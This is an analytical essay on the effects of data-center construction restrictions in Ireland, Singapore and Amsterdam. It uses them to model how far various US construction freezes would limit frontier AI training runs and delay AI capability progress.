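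The growth continued because developers already held many connection contracts. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts the contracted total at 2 gigawatts, mostly in greater Dublin. Data centers drew an average of 875 megawatts in 2025, or 44% of that. The contracts could cover the whole increase in average demand since 2021, about 420 megawatts, and still leave more than a gigawatt unused.

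It's less clear how much of the increase came from new buildings. Echo Live's *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022* reported that the statistics office attributed that year's growth to both existing data centers using more electricity and new ones joining the grid, but the office didn't say how much each contributed. EirGrid doesn't give the date of each contract either. If William Fry is right about the moratorium, nearly all of the growth came from contracts that developers signed before November 2021.

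The contracts could support growth for several more years. Data centers seldom draw their full contracted power. If they eventually averaged 70% of it, or 1,400 megawatts, reaching that level would take almost seven years at the pace of 2025, when average demand rose by 79 megawatts.

The regulator replaced the 2021 direction on December 12, 2025. A new data center must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its demand, and meet 80% of its consumption from renewable sources. Operators have a "six-year glide path" to meet the requirements, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). Applications already in progress stay under the 2021 rules.

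This policy gives data centers a way to connect to the grid again, but not in Dublin. When a power line has a fault, nearby generators feed current into it, and circuit breakers must be strong enough to interrupt that current. Fault currents around Dublin are already too close to the breakers' limits for EirGrid to connect more generators to the existing network there. Because the new policy requires data centers to bring generators, EirGrid considers the region "fully constrained".

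Galway, Limerick and Cork could each take perhaps 50 to 100 megawatts, but probably not until the mid-2030s because of other work on the grid. EirGrid has found interest in another 6 gigawatts of data centers, which would double Ireland's peak demand.

### Amsterdam

On July 11, 2019, Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, each passed a preparatory decision on data centers. A Dutch municipal council can pass such a decision to keep the existing situation in place while officials work on new zoning rules. Most Dutch data centers and new applications were in these two municipalities.

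Haarlemmermeer's decision lasted a year and covered the whole municipality, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019). Officials had to put building-permit applications on hold, and owners could not change the use of land or buildings. The second rule would also have stopped someone from converting a warehouse into a data center, which some US proposals might allow. Projects already under way could continue, according to *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* by the Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade group.

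The Dutch government told parliament that Amsterdam's freeze was necessary because of the sector's energy demand and a lack of suitable space, and that the municipalities expected to have a new regional policy by the end of 2019 (Tweede Kamer (2019)). The municipalities missed that date, and Computable reported that six months into the freeze they were still approving no new building plans. Haarlemmermeer adopted its policy on October 22, 2020, three months after the one-year freeze was due to lapse.

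The new policies rationed growth. Amsterdam allowed 670 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts for a data center) by 2030 in four designated areas, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area*. The same source puts Haarlemmermeer's allowance at 750 MVA, but *Increasing control of data centre locations*, by the law firm Stibbe, puts it at 550 MVA. Haarlemmermeer's policy (Gemeente Haarlemmermeer, 2020) covers expansions as well as new sites and exempts only facilities of up to 0.5 MVA.

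Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Beschikbare ontwikkelruimte voor datacenters* (2025) lists the capacity that the municipality counts toward the allowance. The earliest application is from July 2021 and the earliest permit is from March 2022. So a freeze meant to last 12 months led to 32 months without a permit that counts toward the allowance. Some developers may have received permits under older plans during that time, which the list would leave out.

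By January 2025, the municipality had granted permits for about 280 megawatts, or about 65 a year since it adopted the policy. Each permit took between 8 and 25 months. Developers were still waiting for decisions on about 400 more megawatts, all from applications filed in 2023. If Stibbe's figure for the allowance is correct, the municipality can't approve them all. The register lists permits and applications, not operating data halls, so it doesn't show how much capacity opened during the freeze.

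In February 2022, the Dutch government imposed a national ban on new data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and have at least 70 megawatts of connected power, except in parts of two northern municipalities. It later made the rule permanent. Those municipalities already had the country's two "hyperscale" sites, which belong to Microsoft and Google. New Carlisle has about 16 times the threshold power, so the national rule comes much closer to limiting frontier training sites than Amsterdam's local freeze did.

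### What capacity would have been without the restrictions

The clearest estimate is for Ireland, where data-center electricity use grew by an average of 21.6% a year from 2015 to 2021. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 5,930 gigawatt-hours in 2023 and 8,770 in 2025.

In 2023, two years after the regulator acted, actual use was 7% above this trend. By 2025, it was 13% below, or about eight months behind. The shortfall is larger if the trend is based on the last two years before the direction, when growth averaged 27% a year. At that rate, use would have reached 10,400 gigawatt-hours in 2025. Actual use was 26% lower, or about 15 months behind.

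Neither figure isolates the effect of the regulator's decision. EirGrid says that it could connect so many data centers only because engineers had built large power lines into Dublin in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the spare capacity is now mostly gone. Even without a new rule, many applicants would probably have had to wait for new lines.

In Singapore, approvals are a better measure than capacity because they are defined more consistently. Officials approved an average of 154 megawatts a year in the five years to early 2021. At that rate, they would have approved nearly 1,100 megawatts in the seven years after the pause began, but they awarded only about 280. This shortfall of about 800 megawatts is more than half of Singapore's present capacity. Over two-fifths of it arose after the pause ended, because the government released new capacity slowly.

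But 154 megawatts a year may be the wrong comparison. That rate alarmed the government, which might have slowed approvals even without the pause. At the previous five-year period's rate of 61 megawatts a year, officials would have approved about 430 megawatts since 2019, only 150 more than they did. On the other hand, the five years to early 2021 include part of the pause, so the rate just before the pause could have been higher than 154.

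Amsterdam's limits were well below expected demand. Haarlemmermeer's policy cites a forecast of 2,500 MVA for the wider region by 2030, while the two municipalities together allowed between 1,220 and 1,420 MVA. Developers could build some of the remainder in other towns in the region. Power was also short before the freeze, so a building permit would not have helped a developer who couldn't get power. Buck Consultants International and CE Delft (2020) found that most of the region had very little electricity available for additional data centers, and that expanding the grid would take considerable time and money.

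Ireland offers a rough comparison for Singapore, whose pause was already in force in 2020, because the Irish regulator didn't issue its direction until late 2021. Data-center electricity use grew 22% in Ireland in 2020 and 24% in Singapore. The pause therefore had no obvious effect in its first full year, as one would expect with so many approved projects still to come. But this compares only two countries in the first year of the pandemic, and EirGrid already had its own milder restrictions.

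For Dublin and Amsterdam, the natural comparison is with Frankfurt, London and Paris, the other large European markets. But a company that couldn't build in Amsterdam might have gone to Frankfurt. Frankfurt would then have grown faster because of Amsterdam's freeze, and comparing the two cities would exaggerate how much capacity the freeze prevented.

All of these estimates are weak, since there are only three cases, the authorities acted because growth was already straining land or power, and the pandemic changed demand for cloud services midway through the period. The evidence on timing is more convincing. In Ireland, where the data are good, a restriction that exempted existing contracts took more than two years to bring consumption below its earlier trend.

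### Singapore's place in the US debate

Purser predicts in Asterisk that a US moratorium would push construction abroad, citing Singapore as part of the evidence. Purser argues that the regional buildout of compute "continued regardless" of the pause there, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

Malaysia's data-center industry has grown a lot. Its data centers drew 1,102 megawatts in April 2026 and had approval for up to 2,050 (Choy 2026, *Malaysia's data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity*). The government projects that their electricity use could rise about sevenfold by 2035 (Ikram and Achariam 2026). Much of the early interest was in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. A data center there can serve Singaporean customers almost as well as one in the city. A freeze can therefore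 limit capacity in one city while total capacity in the region keeps growing.

Without the pause, regional capacity might have grown even faster, because companies could have built in Singapore as well. It is also unclear how much of Johor's growth the pause caused. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*, a law-firm analysis, also lists scarce land, strict planning controls and environmental rules as reasons companies looked elsewhere. Singapore's construction costs are the second highest in the world, so some companies would surely have gone to Johor anyway.

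Purser's example suggests that data-center construction moves easily out of a small, expensive city when there is cheap land next door. The United States has no neighbor that could take over its construction on the same terms. Purser cites a projection that data-center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. That increase is less than a tenth of the 25 gigawatts that US builders have already started for 2027 alone. Malaysia's entire approved demand is smaller still. Other countries could build faster if US developers brought them money and chips, but they would still need years to replace what a strict US freeze blocked. The federal bill would also restrict chip exports to most of them.

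### How far the results apply to the United States

The restrictions in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam affected markets the size of one or two frontier campuses. All the data centers in Ireland together draw less power than the New Carlisle campus. The US holds nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and most of the largest training sites, so a much smaller share of the capacity blocked by a US freeze could be built in other countries at first.

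Frontier training also depends less on location than most of the data-center work around Amsterdam. Haarlemmermeer's policy distinguishes between "warm" data, which needs fast connections and a nearby internet exchange, and "cold" data, which can sit almost anywhere. Most growth around Amsterdam was in warm data. The municipality expected data-center developers to leave the country if it didn't meet at least part of that demand, because no other Dutch location would be able to offer the same connections for seven to ten years. Frontier training is more like cold data, because an AI company can train a model a thousand kilometers from its customers. Training would therefore be easier to move than ordinary cloud services if another country had the power and the chips.

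Filling existing data centers would probably add less computing power in the United States than it did in Singapore or Ireland. Cloud companies lease space before their customers need all of it, and Irish data centers still use less than half of their contracted power. But AI developers are already short of chips and turn on new ones as soon as they can. Nvidia estimates that a gigawatt site draws about 600 megawatts on average, which leaves some room, but less than Dublin had.

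Which projects a freeze exempts matters at least as much. Ireland in effect exempted every project with a connection contract, which left more than a gigawatt for later growth, more than data centers there use today. A US law that exempted projects with signed grid agreements could allow a similarly long period of growth. If it exempted only buildings already under construction, most of the exempt capacity would open within about two years, and the freeze would start to hold back growth much sooner than Ireland's restrictions did.

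A delay would also leave frontier developers with a far larger shortfall than Irish data centers had, because frontier training compute grows faster. Irish consumption fell eight months behind a trend of 21.6% a year, which left it 13% lower than it would have been. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a developer that fell eight months behind would be training with about a third of the compute it would otherwise have had.

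Electricity figures can't be used to determine how large such a delay would be, because they don't reflect improvements in hardware. A data hall in Dublin that replaced its servers in 2023 could do more computing with the same electricity. Irish computing capacity has therefore probably grown by more than the 91% rise in electricity use since 2021. The difference would be larger for AI chips, whose energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year.

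## The combined effect over one, two and five years

Multiplying power, operations per joule, share, utilization and duration gives the size of the training run that each kind of freeze would still allow. The estimate below is for one leading developer, modeled on OpenAI, that can link its sites. It assumes that the freeze starts in December 2026 and stays in force, and that the developer gets no more computing power abroad than it would have without the freeze.

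### The assumptions

Counting the fleet in H100e combines the first two factors, power and operations per joule.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet in December 2026 | 5 million H100e | 6 million H100e | 7 million H100e |
| Share of the fleet given to one run | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| Utilization | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Duration of the run | 100 days | 150 days | 270 days |
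| Fleet growth in 2027 without a freeze | 2.5× | 3× | 4× |
| Fleet growth in each later year without a freeze | 2× | 2.5× | 3× |
| Part of the 2027 growth in halls already under construction | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Part of the 2028 growth in halls already under construction | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Part of the 2028 growth that needs no frozen permit | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Fleet gain from outbidding other users in a strict freeze | None | 1.5× | 2× |
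| Yearly gain from newer chips once new halls run out | 12% | 35% | 40% |

The central share is what OpenAI spent on research in 2025, and the high share is close to Anthropic's research share in early 2026. The utilization range is the one Denain and Wu used for pretraining. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centers to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts would be a little over twice what outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have this month, and more efficient chips would make its computing power grow about threefold. The 2.5-fold growth after that matches recent growth in chip sales.

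Some of the other figures are guesses. Barkin and colleagues found builders at work on about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027, but for 2028 they say only that work on most of it hasn't started. The permit figure is the least certain. Its high value is based on an audit, reported by Tom's Hardware, in which local moratoria threatened to delay only 11% of the capacity in their areas. A national freeze that also covered on-site power, as the Texas pause does, would stop much more. Before the November elections, Barkin and colleagues calculated that the states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause had roughly 30 gigawatts due in 2028, about half the national total.

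With the central values, the largest run the developer could do today is:

6×10^6 × 0.5 × 10^15 × 0.25 × 1.3×10^7 seconds ≈ 10^28 FLOP

That is 20 times the estimate for Grok 4 and twice the 5×10^27 FLOP that the largest runs would have reached by now if they had kept growing fivefold a year. Setting the fleet, share, utilization and duration all to their low values gives 1.6×10^27 FLOP, and setting them all high gives 3.8×10^28. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so a more realistic range is about 4×10^27 to 2×10^28.

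### The largest possible run

The percentages compare each run with fivefold yearly growth from 5×10^27 FLOP.

| | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold yearly growth | 2.5×10^28 | 1.3×10^29 | 1.6×10^31 |
| No freeze | 2.9×10^28 (117%) | 7.3×10^28 (58%) | 1.1×10^30 (7%) |
| Permit freeze | 2.8×10^28 (112%) | 5.0×10^28 (40%) | 1.2×10^29 (0.8%) |
| New-starts freeze | 2.4×10^28 (97%) | 3.5×10^28 (28%) | 8.7×10^28 (0.6%) |
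| Strict freeze | 1.2×10^28 (49%) | 1.5×10^28 (12%) | 1.5×10^28 (0.1%) |

Under a strict freeze, the developer can enlarge its fleet only by outbidding other companies for capacity. It would have an estimated 7.5 million H100e after one year and 9 million after two, as other companies' contracts run out. Nine million would be about a third of the AI chips now running in the United States, which probably total 24 to 31 million H100e. A second developer could also reach that size, but there aren't enough chips for four to do so, so the fleet stops growing at 9 million.

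Under a new-starts freeze, the developer gets three-quarters of the chips it would have added in 2027 and a quarter of those it would have added in 2028. Its fleet reaches 15 million H100e by the end of 2027 and 22 million by the end of 2028. From 2029 it grows only through newer chips, reaching about 54 million by the end of 2031. A permit freeze blocks an estimated 6% of the 2027 growth and 50% of the 2028 growth, after which the fleet again grows only through newer chips. It reaches 17 million by the end of 2027, 31 million by the end of 2028 and 76 million by the end of 2031. A permit freeze that had a high size threshold or exempted power plants would bring these figures closer to the no-freeze row.

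Each estimate in the table could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. Comparisons between rows are more reliable, because an error in utilization or duration would change every row by the same factor. The table also treats the chips available at each date as if the developer had them for the whole run, which makes the figures for fast-growing fleets up to a fifth too high.

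The fivefold row soon stops being a useful comparison. A single run using all 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 would have performed about 5×10^28 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP reaches that size in a little under three years, around May 2028. By the end of 2031, a run on the fivefold trend would need 4.8 billion H100e, more than four-fifths of all the AI chips ever sold by then, even if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses earlier data to make the same point, that runs can't outgrow the total stock of chips indefinitely.

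The no-freeze row is therefore a fairer comparison for the later years. A strict freeze would cut the largest possible training run to 42% of that row's figure after one year, 20% after two and about 1% after five. A new-starts freeze would cut it to 83%, 48% and 8% over the same periods.

The table also depends on how large today's runs are. If they are near 5×10^27 FLOP, a strict freeze would start to hold them below the fivefold trend in about six months. But Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests that the runs may be much smaller. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the 2026 models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. If the largest run so far is about 5×10^26 FLOP, the hardware available under a strict freeze could sustain the fivefold trend for about two more years, and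 if it is 10^26, for about three. The size of the latest runs is a much better guide to when the limit would start than the number of data centers under construction.

### When each channel runs out

| Channel | Possible gain | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Giving half of the fleet to one run | Included in today's 10^28 FLOP | With the first such run |
| Linking sites | 2×, compared with using only Colossus 2 | When the run uses every chip the developer can spare |
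| Longer runs | 1.8×, from 150 days to nine months | When runs reach nine months |
| Outbidding other users | 1.5× | Around the end of 2028 |
| Finishing projects under way | 3.6×, from 6 to 22 million H100e | Mostly by the end of 2028 |
| Newer chips in existing halls | 35% a year | No fixed date, but slower once low-precision gains end |
| Better algorithms | About 3× a year in effective compute | No fixed date |

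The first four of these are one-off gains. A developer that gives half of its fleet to a training run this year can't double its training compute next year by giving half again. Finishing projects can raise computing power for about two years, perhaps with a few late campus phases in 2029. Only better chips and algorithms could keep adding to progress after five years, and a strict freeze would block the chips.

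Multiplying all these gains together would count some chips and electricity twice. If half the fleet is training one model and the other half is serving users, no chips are left for experiments during those 150 days. Longer reasoning for users needs the same chips, so the estimate doesn't add anything for it. Converted crypto mines don't get a separate row because construction forecasts probably include many of them already.

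Newer chips also need electricity, so they will go into new halls as long as those are opening. The estimate therefore includes no gain from replacing old chips until 2029. An operator might start replacing chips sooner in halls full of H100s, which would make the two-year figure for a freeze on new starts slightly too low.

### From smaller runs to a delay in capability

A run one-fifth the size doesn't mean a model one-fifth as good. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the estimate can also give a delay. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year with or without a freeze. In the first year, effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold without a freeze and 1.25 × 3 = 3.75-fold under a strict one:

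ln 3.75 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.60

The developer would make about seven months of ordinary progress in twelve, leaving it five months behind.

| Months behind the no-freeze path | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit freeze | Less than 1 | 2 | 13 |
| New-starts freeze | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Strict freeze | 5 | 10 | 26 |

The delay depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for recent frontier models, one year of a strict freeze would delay progress by less than four months. If a shortage of chips for experiments cut the improvement from threefold to twofold a year, the delay would be seven months for a one-year freeze and more than three years for a five-year freeze.

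One critic of the moratorium has predicted that even a full year's freeze might delay frontier capabilities by only months, because developers would put their money into research on existing chips and into energy supply. The table's results are consistent with that prediction for every kind of freeze, but for slightly different reasons. Over one year, most of the offset comes from improvements to algorithms that developers would have made anyway. Extra research money would mostly push up the rent on the same chips, and extra power plants would add almost nothing until the freeze ended. The prediction also has little bearing on a freeze with no end date, such as the one in the federal bill, whose effect grows each year.

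*Resolved*, an essay on a debate motion for a moratorium, argues the opposite, that halting construction slows AI scaling unless developers immediately build everything elsewhere. This is right for a strict freeze but mostly wrong for the first year of a freeze on new starts, because about three-quarters of that year's growth would come from data halls already under construction.

No row of the table supports Koopman and Frazier's claim that pausing data centers is pausing AI. Even during a five-year strict freeze, AI would make almost three years of ordinary progress. Epoch AI has considered a milder slowdown, in which the leading developers use up the world's spare chips and can grow only as fast as chip production. It sees no reason to expect a "wall" then, because companies can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that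 limiting capabilities research to 15% of developers' compute would cause a delay of about a year. That is close to the ten-month delay from a two-year strict freeze, which isn't surprising, because both would cut research compute to a fraction of what developers would otherwise use. But Larsen and Dean were estimating the date of an intelligence explosion, and the two figures could agree by chance.

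### Could a freeze take effect sooner?

If developers can't link their sites efficiently, the largest campus limits the size of a training run. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100e. Used entirely for one 150-day run, it would perform about 5×10^27 operations, roughly the current level of the fivefold trend. In that case, a strict freeze would allow growth only through longer runs and better utilization.

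But a single-site limit would hold developers back even without a freeze. Epoch AI expects no data center to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The freeze would start to hold developers back further only about a year from now, when Goodnight, Cedar Rapids and Hyperion failed to open, but the effect would then be large. The single-site argument also depends on linked data centers working badly for training, and Google and Microsoft have invested heavily in making them work. Epoch AI says that training clusters spread over several campuses are uncommon, though developers have demonstrated them below frontier scale.

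Investors could react much faster than builders. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they fund perhaps a tenfold increase at a time, rather than a thousandfold expansion at once, and wait to see what the resulting models earn before funding the next. Each tenfold increase also adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the model, because the developer has to move from renting chips to building data centers and eventually to paying for new chip factories. A freeze would lengthen the wait further, and investors wouldn't know when it would end. They might stop funding new projects as soon as they thought a freeze was likely, before Congress had voted.

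Some evidence supports this worry. Large technology companies' spending on data centers and equipment was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so they increasingly need outside money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that companies often have to arrange loans in advance, and that a delay can force them to renegotiate a deal or lose it.

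Their financial model also shows why most investors might stay. A one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million, only 5.5% of its value over twelve years, so a project that was very profitable before the delay would probably still be worth finishing. A freeze would also make any exempt hall more valuable, since tenants would have fewer halls to choose from. In an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

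Epoch AI's estimates of lead times have also proved too long in at least one important case. In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but it now projects January 2028.

A fall in chip orders is probably the best reason to think the table understates the effect. Most of the world's AI chips go to the United States, so manufacturers would notice the lost demand immediately. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, and building an advanced one from scratch takes four to five. If US customers canceled orders in 2027 because they had nowhere to put the chips, manufacturers would postpone factories that should have opened around 2030. Fewer new chips would then be available for existing data centers, so the table's later figures for the two looser freezes would be too high.

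A shortage of chips could also make a freeze matter less. Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips may replace buildings and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. In that case, some of the data halls a freeze blocked would have stood partly empty anyway.

### After the freeze ends

During a freeze, companies can still secure land, design halls and order transformers for when it ends. Independent owners may be able to build power plants next to frozen sites. Researchers will also have found new training methods by the end of the freeze, including some that help only in large runs. If all of this has accumulated, growth could be much faster after the freeze than before it.

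Suppose Congress lifts a strict freeze after two years, and builders need another year to finish 25 gigawatts of half-built halls. If 70% of that power went to AI chips, with about as much computing power per watt as in a Vera Rubin hall, the US would gain around 44 million H100e. A developer with a third of all US chips could then do a training run of 3.8×10^28 FLOP, 2.6 times as large as during the freeze. Runs ordinarily grow by close to that much each year, so the developer would still be about 20 months behind in the size of its runs, as it was when the freeze ended.

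Catching up would take more preparation. If owners had 60 gigawatts ready to finish in that first year (about as much as SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2028), the largest run would grow almost fivefold, to about 7×10^28 FLOP, and the developer would be about a year behind. This would require over 100 million H100e of new chips to arrive within the year, several times what US customers probably bought in 2026.

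Those chips might not exist. Few companies would buy chips to leave in a warehouse, because newer models would soon make them obsolete. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect chips to end up in storage mainly when operators have committed to long-term deliveries. If the freeze had also discouraged companies from building new chip factories, the rebound could take years. A shortage of electricians and pipefitters could also slow it, since those who lost their jobs in 2027 would have found others by 2029.

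The rebound in algorithms wouldn't depend on factories. If OpenAI's burst of pretraining progress in 2026 came from research accumulated while it couldn't scale up, something similar could happen across the industry after a freeze. Developers would still be behind where they would have been without the freeze, unless the rebound was far larger than in these examples, but each new model could be a bigger improvement on the last. Safety researchers would have extra time before the first of those models, but less time than usual between each model and the next.
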